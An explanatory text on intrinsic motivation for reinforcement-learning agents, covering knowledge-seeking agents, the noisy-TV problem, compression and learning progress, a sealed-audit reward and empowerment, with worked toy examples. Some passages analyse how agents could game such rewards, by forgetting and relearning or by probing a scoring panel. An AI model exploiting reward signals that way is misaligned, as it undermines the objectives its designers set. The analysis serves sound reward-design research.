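Theorists have studied agents that pursue this kind of reward when their hypotheses include every computable environment, as in the theory of AIXI. A computable environment is any rule that a program could use to turn the agent's actions into observations. The prior gives each environment a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simple environments start out more probable than complicated ones. Ray Solomonoff had used such a prior in his theory of prediction, and Orseau described his 2011 agent as "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". It predicts as Solomonoff's theory prescribes and acts as AIXI does, but it seeks knowledge rather than reward.

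The agent looks several steps ahead, which matters even in the four rooms. If it stands in the cupboard and already knows the floor plan, walking into the lever room teaches it nothing. It has to look at least two steps ahead to see that the walk leads to a bit of information.

The 2011 paper has two versions of the agent. One is rewarded with $-\log_2 \xi$, the surprise from the previous section, computed with the universal prior. The other is rewarded with $-\xi$, which also favours observations the agent thought unlikely but stays between $-1$ and 0. Rewarding surprise makes sense if every hypothesis is deterministic, because there is then no noise to subtract, so expected surprise equals expected information gain, as in the lever room. Orseau proved that, for deterministic computable worlds and a class of planning horizons, the value of the agent's behaviour, measured by its own reward,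 converges to the highest value possible in the true environment.

The equivalence does not hold in random worlds. The static room attracts both versions. The first goes there like any agent rewarded for surprise, and the second goes because its expected reward there is close to 0, the maximum possible. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that his agent might mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever.

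The universal prior causes another problem because some programs stop producing output. The probabilities of the next observation can then add up to less than 1, and a surprise-seeking agent can mistake the missing probability for something to learn. Take two equally likely worlds. Action A produces an observation one time in ten (a 0 in the first world, a 1 in the second) and otherwise ends the interaction. Action B produces a 0 half the time in both worlds and otherwise ends the interaction. The agent can tell the worlds apart only by choosing A, but the entropy formula gives A 0.43 bits and B 0.5, so the agent picks B and learns nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this, giving A 1 bit and B 0.

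*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced surprise with expected information gain and allowed for random environments. Its agent, KL-KSA (Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeking agent), works with any countable list of hypotheses and any prior over them. The guarantees require that the prior gives the true environment a probability above zero and that the total reward is finite. A finite horizon, discounting or a prior with finite entropy can keep the reward finite.

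Under these conditions, Orseau and colleagues showed that the agent learns to predict the results of actions it does not take, which an ordinary reward-seeker need not do. An AIXI-like agent that earns points for the third lamp in the hall will learn what its own button presses do, but it may never find out what the lever does, because it doesn't expect enough reward from the lever to justify walking to it. The knowledge-seeker keeps exploring wherever its remaining hypotheses make different predictions. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent's total expected information gain can't exceed that entropy, so the remaining gain must eventually run out. When it does, the hypotheses the agent still considers plausible must largely agree about every plan within its horizon, including the plans it never carries out.

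This doesn't mean it identifies the true world. Aslanides gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Until then, no observation can refute it, and there is always another such hypothesis with a later date.

Second, KL-KSA does not count noise as information, for the reason the table shows. Orseau also expected it to be less single-minded than his first agent. He told Muehlhauser that it seemed likely to leave a source of information after a while, explore elsewhere and come back later.

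The third result is that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. In the interview, Orseau contrasted it with an agent built to predict all possible futures, which might jump into such a trap for the same reason that a surprise-minimising agent prefers the cupboard. KL-KSA gives the jump no value because it expects zero bits from a locked cupboard and would miss the bit in the lever room by going in.

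But the agent avoids the trap only to protect its access to information. Suppose an unmarked door leads to a locked cupboard with probability 1/2 and is otherwise harmless. Opening it yields 1 bit, the same as pulling the lever. If we ignore walking time, an agent that plans far enough ahead pulls the lever first and then opens the door, because this order yields 2 bits and the reverse yields only 1.5 on average. Once the agent has pulled the lever, being trapped would not keep it from learning anything else, so it opens the door.

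### Tests in a maze

Orseau and colleagues report that KL-KSA behaved as expected in a variety of toy experiments. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) compared it with the two earlier agents in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. Each agent could move in four directions or stand still, and saw only which neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability 3/4. The knowledge-seeking agents did not value the points, but the random rewards were part of what they observed. The researchers measured the share of the maze each agent explored, averaged over 50 runs. The agents planned six steps ahead and estimated the value of each plan from 600 simulated futures.

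In one test from the thesis, a tile beside the starting point produced observations drawn at random from a large set. Both surprise-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched it. KL-KSA ignored it and explored normally.

The agents were also given two different models of the same maze. In one, the agent knew the whole layout and was unsure only which tile held the dispenser. Once it found the dispenser, the payouts were the only randomness left, so the surprise-seekers stayed to watch them. KL-KSA had nothing left to learn and moved at random, which took it through slightly more of the maze than the others.

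In the second model the agent was unsure about every tile separately. All three agents explored more, KL-KSA considerably more. In one run it passed the dispenser early and kept going. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze, and it was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited because it never became certain about them. After $n$ visits to an empty tile, the agent's probability that the tile was empty was $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is only 10/11 after nine visits. The walls, the dispenser and the reward formula were the same in both cases, so the change from wandering aimlessly to searching almost the whole maze came from the agent's list of possible mazes.

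### Disagreement among models

No computer can run the universal agent, and even small lists of hypotheses take a lot of computation. Aslanides and colleagues point out that a 6-by-6 grid with two kinds of tile allows about 70 billion different mazes, too many to store. One remedy is variational inference, which replaces the exact posterior with a close match from a simpler family of distributions. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* notes that knowledge-seeking and other intrinsic motivations could benefit from such approximations.

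Another remedy is to let a handful of neural networks stand in for the list of hypotheses. The networks start from different random weights and learn from the agent's experience. For each action the agent considers, every network predicts the next observation, and the reward is the variance of their predictions:

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(f_k - \bar f\right)^2$$

Here $f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and $\bar f$ is the average over all $K$ networks. Suppose four networks predict whether pulling the lever will light the lamp, with 1 for lit and 0 for unlit. If two predict 1 and two predict 0, the variance is 1/4, and after the first pull their predictions should converge. In the static room, well-trained networks all predict 1/2 for every pixel, so their disagreement is zero, although their prediction error never shrinks.

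The approximation can fail because a few networks may agree by chance. If the four were independent draws from the agent's beliefs, they would all make the same prediction about the lever one time in eight with the even prior, and about 66 per cent of the time with the 0.9/0.1 prior. The agent would then see no reason to pull the lever. Real networks usually share a design and much of their training data, so they are not independent and can all be confidently wrong in the same way. They could also all predict 1/2 for the lamp because they have no evidence either way, and the agent could not then distinguish its ignorance from noise.

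The opposite mistake occurs early in training, when the networks disagree about pure noise. If each network has learned a pixel's average from its own sample of $n$ pictures, the variance between their estimates is about $1/(4n)$, or 0.025 after ten pictures and 0.0025 after a hundred. This disagreement fades, as it should, while the agent learns how random the pixels are, but an agent that kept encountering new kinds of noise would keep exploring them.

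Variance also doesn't measure how much an observation would tell the agent. Suppose two equally likely rules predict dial readings 1 unit apart, so the variance between the predictions is 1/4. If the needle jitters by about 0.01 units, one reading shows which rule is right and gives the agent 1 bit. If it jitters by about 100 units, a reading gives about 0.00002 bits, though the variance is still 1/4. Mutual information doesn't depend on units or labels, but recording the dial in centimetres rather than metres multiplies the variance by 10,000. The engineer's choice of units can therefore change what an agent that relies on variance finds interesting.

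### How autonomous is the agent?

Orseau described his knowledge-seeker as "completely autonomous", which is fair in the sense that it needs no teacher. The agent also avoids the usual conflict between exploring and collecting reward because, as Orseau told Muehlhauser, its exploration is exploitation. He added that an agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment, but it can't fake knowledge.

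But the agent still needs a list of hypotheses, and its guarantees depend on the true one being on the list. Aslanides calls this the only strong assumption in the setup, and says that knowledge is an objective quantity only once someone has chosen the hypotheses and the prior.

A change to the lever room shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the lamp ignores the lever and lights at random half the time. The agent considers only two rules, that the lamp follows the lever nine times in ten or that it does the opposite nine times in ten. Each pull is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds between the rules by nine, so the odds keep returning to even. Each time they do, the agent expects to gain 0.53 bits from the next pull. It therefore keeps pulling the lever forever, once again treating noise as information. Adding a third hypothesis, that the lamp is random, would fix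 this.

Listing every computable environment is meant to ensure that the true one is never left out. This works if the real world is computable and the agent is outside it. Orseau himself objects to the second condition. He told Muehlhauser that the standard framework places the process that chooses the agent's actions outside the environment, whereas any program we actually build will be part of the world and computed by it. The ideal knowledge-seeker uses an average over all programs, and no program can compute that average, so a world containing a second such agent would probably not be on its list.

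An agent that seeks information can also be steered by limiting what it has left to learn. An engineer who wants it to press the third button in the hall could tell it everything about its world except how often that button fails. The agent would then walk to the hall and press the button, much as it would for a reward designed to make it do so. But each press would teach it less, on average, than the one before, so the engineer would have to keep finding new things it doesn't know.

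## Learning progress and compression progress

An agent that seeks information gain needs a list of hypotheses about its world and a probability for each. Most learning programs instead have only a model that makes predictions and a training rule that adjusts the model when it is wrong. Such a program can still reward itself for learning by tracking how fast its predictions improve.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress to correct a flaw in his own earlier approach. In 1990 he had rewarded an agent in proportion to its model's prediction errors, assuming that the model would improve wherever its errors were large. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) gave two reasons why it might not. Some parts of the world are random, so errors there never shrink. Other parts follow rules that are hard to learn, and the agent would do better to start with easier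 ones. The size of an error doesn't distinguish these cases, so the agent has to predict how far the error would fall with more training.

His new agent had an extra network that estimated the size of the model's error in each situation, and the reward was the drop in that estimate after a training step. He tested it in a simulated world of 100 states, where some responses were random and others fixed. The model's error on the fixed responses fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve.

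### Counting saved bits

Schmidhuber later measured improvement by compression. A model that gives an observation probability $p$ makes it possible to record that observation in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better predictions mean a shorter record. The reward in Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, is, in its simplest form,

$$r_{t+1} = L(h_{t+1}; M_t) - L(h_{t+1}; M_{t+1})$$

Here $h_{t+1}$ is the agent's whole history, including the newest observation, $M_t$ is the old model, $M_{t+1}$ is the improved one, and $L$ is the number of bits needed to record the history with a given model. Both terms use the same history, so the agent can't earn a reward by moving to data that are easier to predict.

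In the full version, $L$ also includes the length of the model itself. Otherwise, a model that simply stored every picture from the static room would reduce the encoded length of each from 20 bits to 0. With the model's length included, each stored picture adds 20 bits to the model, so $L$ does not fall.

For an ideal learner in the four rooms, the results match those for information gain. The views in the cupboard and the hall cost 0 bits under the old model and the new one, and each picture in the static room costs 20 bits under both. In the lever room, the first result costs 1 bit before the agent learns the rule and 0 bits afterwards, so the agent earns 1 bit once. (If stating the rule also costs a bit, the agent breaks even after one pull and saves a bit after two.)

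The two measures differ for learners that have not yet extracted everything from their data. An ideal Bayesian learner changes its beliefs only when it observes something new, but a real learner can find a new pattern in old data. Schmidhuber's example is the decimal expansion of π, which looks random to a learner that only tallies digits, although a short program can compute every digit. An agent that discovered such a program would earn a large reward without seeing another digit. One of his variants also counts computing time, and halving that time is worth as much as saving one bit.

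### Four parts, and a theory of art

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, divides the agent into four parts:

1. A model predicts or compresses the history of actions and observations.
2. A learning algorithm improves the model.
3. An intrinsic reward measures each improvement.
4. A reward optimiser, which is an ordinary reinforcement learner, chooses actions that it expects to bring more of this reward.

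He illustrates the fourth part with a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new, easily learned geometric pattern, and every blue box contains white noise. A red box gives no more reward once the agent has learned its pattern, but the optimiser can learn the lasting policy of opening the next unopened red box.

Schmidhuber believes that the same design explains much of human culture. He thinks a thing is more beautiful to an observer the fewer bits the observer needs to describe it, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. A song someone has just heard ten times is too predictable to be interesting, and one in a completely unfamiliar style seems like noise, so the listener prefers something in between. Newton's law of gravity compresses many observations of falling objects, and Einstein's theory compresses the deviations that Newton's law left unexplained.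 A joke connects familiar ideas so that they take fewer bits to describe together than separately.

The theory explains why tastes differ. Schmidhuber points out that people who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy Schönberg more than people who haven't, presumably because they can find the structure. But most of his evidence is anecdotal, and he proposes experiments to test whether pleasure peaks when predictions improve fastest. Compression progress also doesn't explain why a good joke makes people laugh and a good proof usually doesn't.

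### A robot on a play mat

Testing two models on a whole lifetime of data is slow, and it gets slower as the data accumulates. Schmidhuber's own working systems had used only parts of the history. Robot builders used less computation by comparing the robot's recent errors with its earlier ones.

This comparison goes wrong if the robot changes activity in between. Suppose an agent predicts pictures in the static room by copying earlier ones, and so gets 10 of the 20 pixels wrong on average. When it walks into the cupboard its errors drop to zero, which looks like rapid learning. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, warned that a robot with such a reward would keep switching between activities instead of practising any of them. Their system, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares only like with like:

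1. The robot stores every experience as a combination of what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first, all of these belong to one region.
2. When a region has collected a set number of experiences, the program splits it in two, at the point that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors.
4. The progress in a region is its average error 15 predictions ago minus its average error now, with each average taken over about 25 predictions.
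5. The robot usually chooses the action whose region has shown the most progress, and sometimes acts at random.

They first tried it on a simulated robot that could drive around and make sounds near a toy. Depending on the pitch of the sound, the toy moved at random, jumped to the robot, or stood still. When it stood still, its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The robot began with the pitches that made the toy jump to it, because the result was easiest to predict. It then moved on to the pitches that left the toy still, and largely avoided those that made it move at random. It learned to predict the distance of the stationary toy about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, although the random robot was ahead for roughly the first 3,000 actions.

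In the playground experiment, researchers put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys, one it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite. Three sensors detected whether a toy was visible, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had no built-in knowledge that biting works only on a toy within reach, or that it had to look at a toy it was bashing to detect the bash.

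In the run they describe in detail, the robot acted at random at first and then went through these stages:

1. It moved its head around without biting or bashing.
2. It bit in all directions.
3. It bashed in all directions.
4. It looked around one of the toys, so that the toy kept leaving and re-entering its view.
5. It bit the toy that it could bite, and often succeeded.
6. It bashed the toy that it could bash, and often succeeded.

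Looking has two adjustable settings, biting three and bashing four, so the robot took up the simpler activities first. To see how typical this was, Oudeyer and colleagues trained a simulator on several thousand of the real robot's actions and ran the experiment 200 times. The simulated robot had a period of successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78 per cent. But the full sequence of looking, then clumsy biting and bashing, then skilled biting and bashing appeared in only 34 per cent, even with biting and bashing counted in either order.

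The result is impressive because nobody rewarded the robot for biting or bashing. But its designers made these discoveries much easier by giving it a bite movement, a sensor for things in its mouth and toys with easily recognised labels.

### Knowledge and competence

The playground robot earned its reward for improving its predictions, and its skill at biting was a by-product. If it could have predicted each miss perfectly, it could have made no more progress on those attempts, even if it never caught a toy.

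A reward for progress in competence instead measures how much better the agent gets at reaching goals it sets itself. If $s_g$ is the share of recent attempts at goal $g$ that succeeded, the reward is the rise in $s_g$. In the lever room, the agent earns rewards for both kinds of progress at once, because it learns the rule from its first pull and its chance of lighting the lamp on request rises from 1/2 to 1. But someone may be able to predict exactly where a dropped juggling ball will land and still be unable to juggle. Schmidhuber, who learned to juggle three balls after the age of 25, recalls grinning in the mirror whenever he kept them up a little longer. He counts this improvement as compression progress too, because the sight and feel of his own juggling were new patterns to learn. That explanation may work for a beginner, but it does little to explain why someone keeps practising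 after the patterns have become familiar.

### False progress

Splitting experience into regions removes the false reward for changing rooms, but errors within a single room still vary by chance. In the static room, the number of pixels an agent gets wrong by copying earlier pictures has a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the agent compares its error on each picture only with its error on the one before, it will find a decrease about 44 per cent of the time, although it has learned nothing.

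Averaging over 25 predictions, as the playground robot did, reduces the typical chance change to about half a pixel. In the lever room, an agent that guesses wrong on its first pull and then knows the rule makes only one error, which adds 1/25, or 0.04, to the average. The false progress in the static room is therefore about twelve times the real progress at the lever, and a robot that always chose the room with the greatest recent progress would often return to the static room. Averaging over more predictions would widen the gap, because chance variation shrinks with the square root of the number of predictions, while the effect of the single lever error shrinks in proportion to the number itself.

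The simulated robot avoided this because it could make real improvements over hundreds of steps with its toys. A better predictor would also help. For example, a predictor that gave every pixel a probability of 1/2 would have the same squared error for every picture, so it would never appear to improve.

Hou, An and Du (2025) address this problem in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* by adding a second network. The main network predicts the next observation, and the second predicts the average error the previous version of the main network would have made in the same situation. The reward is this expected old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. They argue that an average is necessary because a single older model might do better on a particular observation by luck, making the reward negative even though the agent has learned something.

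Under simplifying assumptions, including bell-shaped noise, Hou and colleagues prove that their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero only when the gain is zero. This result is weaker than their term "monotone indicator" implies, because a lower bound doesn't guarantee that more information always brings more reward. Their method was inspired by evidence that people monitor their own learning progress. They report that it explored more of a noisy maze and scored higher on Atari games than rival methods.

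### Slow and forgetful learners

A reward for progress depends on the learning algorithm as well as on the world. A simple program earns nothing from either noise or a regularity too difficult for it to learn, because it makes no progress on them. An excellent learner may finish so quickly that it earns very little.

*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) tested agents that were rewarded for the rate at which their errors fell. In one test, some signals drifted over time and others were distractions. With a small step size, meaning that each observation changed the predictions only slightly, the agent chose sensibly among the signals, but its typical error was 0.650. With a step size 32 times larger, the error fell to 0.300, but the agent chose all the signals equally often, so the reward was less useful for guiding its behaviour even though its predictions were better.

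Schmidhuber's formula can also give slow learners a larger reward. Suppose one agent updates its model after every pull of the lever, and another updates only at night, after ten pulls. The first receives a reward of 1 bit. Before the second agent's update, its model still treats the lamp as a coin toss, so encoding the day's results takes 10 bits. After the update, the model includes the rule, and encoding the same results takes no bits. The second agent therefore receives 10 bits for the same discovery (ignoring the bit it takes to state the rule).

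An agent can also gain reward by forgetting a rule and relearning it. Suppose an agent that knows the rule has pulled the lever 100 times. If it forgets the rule, its history becomes 100 bits longer and it loses 100 bits of reward. If it then makes ten more pulls without learning from them and relearns the rule, it gains 110 bits. The net gain is 10 bits, and the agent can repeat the cycle. It might do this without direct control over its memory, because neural networks often lose old skills when they train on something new. (Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor partly to prevent such forgetting.) An agent could gain reward in a similar way by encrypting a simple message and later showing itself the key.

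### Progress on a sealed audit

The profit from forgetting arises because the history grows while the agent is ignorant. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, remove it by testing every version of the model on the same fixed data. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. A sealed audit is a test distribution that the agent can't choose, alter or inspect. If $E(\theta)$ is the average loss of model $\theta$ on the audit, the reward at each step is

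$$r_t = E(\theta_{t-1}) - E(\theta_t)$$

When these rewards are added up, every intermediate term cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = E(\theta_0) - E(\theta_T)$$

The total reward depends only on the first and last models. If the audit consists of ten lamp readings and $E$ is the total number of bits needed to encode them, both the fast and the slow learner earn 10 bits. Forgetting loses 10 bits of reward, and relearning earns them back. The reward has to be signed, because an agent rewarded for gains but not penalized for losses could keep earning reward forever by forgetting and relearning.

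A real audit uses a finite panel of examples. Let $\Delta$ be the most that the average loss on the panel can differ from the true average for any model the agent could reach. The panel loss is then off by at most $\Delta$ for the first model and at most $\Delta$ for the last, so the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most $2\Delta$, however long the agent trains. The reward from noise is also limited. In the static room, an agent that initially gave each pixel a 90 per cent chance of being black could earn about 14.7 bits per picture by learning that black and white are equally likely, but it would earn nothing more after that.

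Mittal and Gupta wrote these arguments in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The check doesn't cover the statistical estimate of $\Delta$, for which they use a standard result. Whether the assumptions hold in practice is a bigger concern than errors in the main proof, which is only a few lines of cancellation. For a large neural network that can memorise the panel, $\Delta$ may be too large for the guarantee to be meaningful.

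Their experiments violated the assumptions one at a time. A model trained directly on a panel of 24 examples showed an apparent gain of 2.39, while its performance on fresh data fell by 1.50. Progress measured on data the agent had selected was about 40 times the progress on the audit. An attacker who saw only the scores, but could submit 8,000 queries to a panel of 200 examples, exceeded the $2\Delta$ limit in all 20 runs. Rounding the scores or drawing fresh examples prevented this.

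They also used the reward to choose training material from 32 sources of grid puzzles, eight of which were pure noise:

| Reward for choosing a source | Accuracy on the test | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the sealed audit | 0.387 | 21.9% |
| None (sources chosen evenly at random) | 0.376 | 25.0% |
| Random network distillation | 0.371 | 25.1% |
| Pathak's learned features | 0.347 | 17.9% |
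| Prediction error | 0.338 | 50.4% |

Progress on the audit clearly did better than prediction error but only slightly better than choosing at random. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge this narrow lead in accuracy and consider its avoidance of noise the more robust result, though Pathak's method avoided noise better.

Someone also has to choose what goes into the audit. If the panel contained only readings from the lever room, the agent would earn nothing for learning about any other room. Mittal and Gupta say that their guarantee doesn't ensure that an audit covers everything its users care about.

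## Empowerment

Surprise, information gain and learning progress are all zero in the hall, because its four buttons do exactly what the agent expects. That same reliability makes empowerment highest there, because the agent's actions can carry a lot of information into its later sensor readings.

Salge and colleagues explain the appeal of empowerment with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by imagining every course their lives might take with and without it. Salge and colleagues think people rely on a rough sense of how prepared they are, and they propose empowerment as a way to measure it.

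### The channel from actions to sensors

Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent and its world with three variables at each step: the sensor reading $S_t$, the action $A_t$, and the state of everything else, $R_t$. The agent chooses $A_t$ after seeing $S_t$. The action and $R_t$ together produce $R_{t+1}$, perhaps with some randomness, and $R_{t+1}$ produces the next reading. The path from an action to a later reading works like a communication channel, on which the agent sends a message by acting and receives it by sensing.

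A channel is a table of probabilities $p(s \mid a)$, one for each pair of sent signal $a$ and received signal $s$. How much information gets through also depends on how often the sender uses each signal, since a sender who always sends the same signal conveys no information, even over a noiseless channel. The capacity of a channel is the mutual information between sent and received signals when the sender uses the frequencies that maximize it.

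Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to sensors. For a sequence of $n$ actions $A^n = (A_t, \ldots, A_{t+n-1})$, it is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

The agent fixes the whole sequence in advance, and only the reading after the last action counts.

The agent must be free to choose its actions, because mutual information alone can't distinguish control from coincidence. Suppose a timer switches the lamp on and off, and the agent habitually raises the lever just before the lamp lights. A record would show 1 bit of mutual information between lever and lamp, although the lever does nothing. Empowerment uses the probabilities that hold when the agent sets the lever regardless of the timer, as an experimenter would, and under those the lamp's state doesn't depend on the lever.

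Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what the agent could do. An agent in the hall has 2 bits of empowerment whether it presses every button in turn or never touches one. The best frequencies are used only to score the situation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies the measure to people and likewise says that the maximising policy scores a state and doesn't predict what the person will do there. An agent driven by empowerment computes this score for the situations it could reach and heads for the one that scores highest.

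### Counting outcomes

Mutual information is $H(S) - H(S \mid A)$. If every sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the reading and the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all the readings the agent can reach are equally likely, so

$$\mathfrak{E} = \log_2 |\mathcal{S}_A|$$

where $|\mathcal{S}_A|$ is the number of different readings the agent can bring about. In the hall there are four, and $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Three presses in a row allow 64 sequences but still only four final readings, so the answer is again 2 bits. If an engineer rewired the fourth button to light the third lamp, the agent could produce only three readings and would have 1.58 bits.

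*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) shows that assuming an agent chooses evenly among its actions, though simpler, can understate its options. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions have the same result. If it chose evenly, its actions would carry only about 0.08 bits. The capacity is 1 bit, because the agent has two distinct options and could use the odd action half the time. Longer plans widen the difference. In another of the paper's examples, most of the 32 possible five-step sequences lead into a trap. Choosing evenly gives the agent the equivalent of 1.14 outcomes, while the capacity corresponds to 2.

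Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose a two-way switch fails 10 per cent of the time, so that "up" turns a light on nine times in ten and "down" turns it off nine times in ten. The agent sends the most information by using both positions equally often, which makes $H(S)$ equal to 1 bit. Knowing the position still leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the light, so empowerment is 0.531 bits. An agent that chose "up" nine times in ten would send only about 0.21 bits, but its empowerment would still be 0.531 bits because empowerment is the most it could send.

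### Finding the maximum

Equal frequencies are not always best. Suppose "down" always turns the light off, but "up" turns it on only half the time. To find the best mixture in cases like this, researchers use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published in 1972:

1. Give every action the same probability. (Other starting points also work, as long as no action starts at zero, because the algorithm could never raise it.)
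2. For each action, compute the divergence $d(a)$ from the average distribution of readings to the distribution that this action produces.
3. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$ and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat until the average of $d(a)$, which is the current estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

Actions with unusual results therefore become more frequent. For the lopsided switch, the numbers are:

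| Round | Probability of "up" | $d$ for "up" | $d$ for "down" | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 bits |
| Second | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 bits |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

The process settles when both actions have results equally far from the average.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the sequences because the algorithm treats each whole sequence as a separate action. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten.

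### What the agent knows

The table below shows the one-step empowerment of the four rooms, using the best frequencies in each.

| Room | Uncertainty about the next reading | Part that remains once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Static room | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0 bits |
| Lever room, rule unknown | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Lever room, rule known | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
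| Hall | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The static room is worth no more than the cupboard, since its million pictures owe nothing to the agent.

The lever room has two empowerment values because the agent can treat an unknown rule in two ways. If it averages over both rules, "up" and "down" each light the lamp half the time, so its choice makes no difference and its empowerment is 0 bits. Salge and colleagues call the capacity of this averaged channel context-free empowerment. If the agent knows which rule holds, it has 1 bit of empowerment under either rule and so 1 bit on average.

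Between these extremes, the agent may recognise some feature of its situation that tells it part of what it needs to know. This feature is a context, $K$, and contextual empowerment is the capacity in each context, averaged over how often each occurs. A notice on the wall that gave the right rule nine times in ten would raise the lever room to 0.531 bits, the same as the unreliable switch. More knowledge never lowers the average:

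$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R)$$

Here $\mathfrak{E}(R)$ is the average for an agent that knows the full state of the world. Salge and colleagues describe a proposal that an agent should look for the smallest context that gives it full empowerment, to work out which features of the world matter to its actions. In the lever room, that context is the rule, and it would not include the latest picture from the static room.

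An agent that is 90 per cent sure of the rule expects to gain 0.469 bits of information from its first pull. Its empowerment is 0.531 bits, so the two add up to exactly 1 bit. The sum is the same for any degree of certainty, because a lamp reading holds one bit, and the agent can learn from the part it can't yet control.

But the formula doesn't reward the agent for turning one into the other. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment in the hall, so it has no reason to walk to a lever that could give it at most 1. If someone locked the hall, an agent that compared only present scores would rate the lever room no higher than the cupboard. An agent that could forecast its own learning would see that one pull raises its empowerment from 0 to 1 bit, and would pull the lever, but it would be learning only as a means to control.

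Mistaken confidence is a bigger problem. If the buttons in the hall were broken but the agent believed they worked, it would compute an empowerment of 2 bits and stay. Since empowerment measures potential influence, the agent wouldn't need to press the buttons and might never find out they were broken.

Letting the agent react to what it sees changes the lever room's score but doesn't give the agent a reason to explore. While the rule is unknown, an agent that must fix two actions in advance has no influence over the second reading. An agent that can respond to the first reading could pull the lever, see the result and then set the lamp as it likes, which gives it 1 bit of what researchers call closed-loop empowerment. Salge and colleagues guessed that this would differ little from the open-loop kind in most cases, and the lever room is an exception. But the room's two-step, closed-loop value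 is 1 bit both before and after the first pull, so the agent still gains no empowerment by pulling.

### Plasticity

The trade-off between control and learning in the lever room resembles a more general result. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as the influence of its observations on its later actions. They measure it with directed information, a relative of mutual information that counts influence only from earlier events to later ones:

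$$I(O \to A) = \sum_i I(O_{1:i-1}; A_i \mid A_{1:i-1})$$

Each term measures how much information the observations so far provide about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions provide. Abel and colleagues extend the quantity to compare any two stretches of time.

An agent's observations are the environment's output, and its actions are the environment's input. Swapping the two roles shows that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. When Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob is both her empowerment and his plasticity. If an agent's actions have no effect on its environment, the agent has no empowerment, however well designed it is.

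Abel and colleagues then prove that the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity, measured over the same stretches of time, has an upper limit set by the length of those stretches and the number of possible actions and observations. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a switch and a light. The light changes at random in the first room, is fully controlled by the switch in the last, and is partly random and partly controlled in the rooms between. The mouse receives the most new information in the first room and has the most control in the last. The limit still allows an agent to alternate between high plasticity and high empowerment over time.

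Plasticity in this sense concerns only behaviour, so it differs from learning. An agent that worked out the rule of the lever but acted exactly as before would have shown no plasticity. Abel and colleagues mention that one could instead measure the influence on an agent's memory or policy.

### The maze

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), computed empowerment in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. The agent could move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, walls blocked some moves, and its sensor reported its position. Nothing was random, so five-step empowerment was the logarithm of the number of cells the agent could reach in five steps. It ranged from 3.46 bits, or 11 cells, to 5.52 bits, or 46 cells. On an open grid it would have been 5.93 bits, or 61 cells, everywhere.

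Cells in the maze with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the other cells, so an agent that sought empowerment would usually end up somewhere central. This is useful because computing average distances requires a map of the whole maze, while computing five-step empowerment requires only the part within five steps.

The match is rough, though, and can easily fail in other mazes. Suppose a long, straight corridor joins two large rooms of equal size. The middle of the corridor has the shortest average distance to all other cells. But in five steps the agent can reach only five cells on each side and the one it stands on, so its empowerment there is 3.46 bits, as low as in the worst cell of the original maze.

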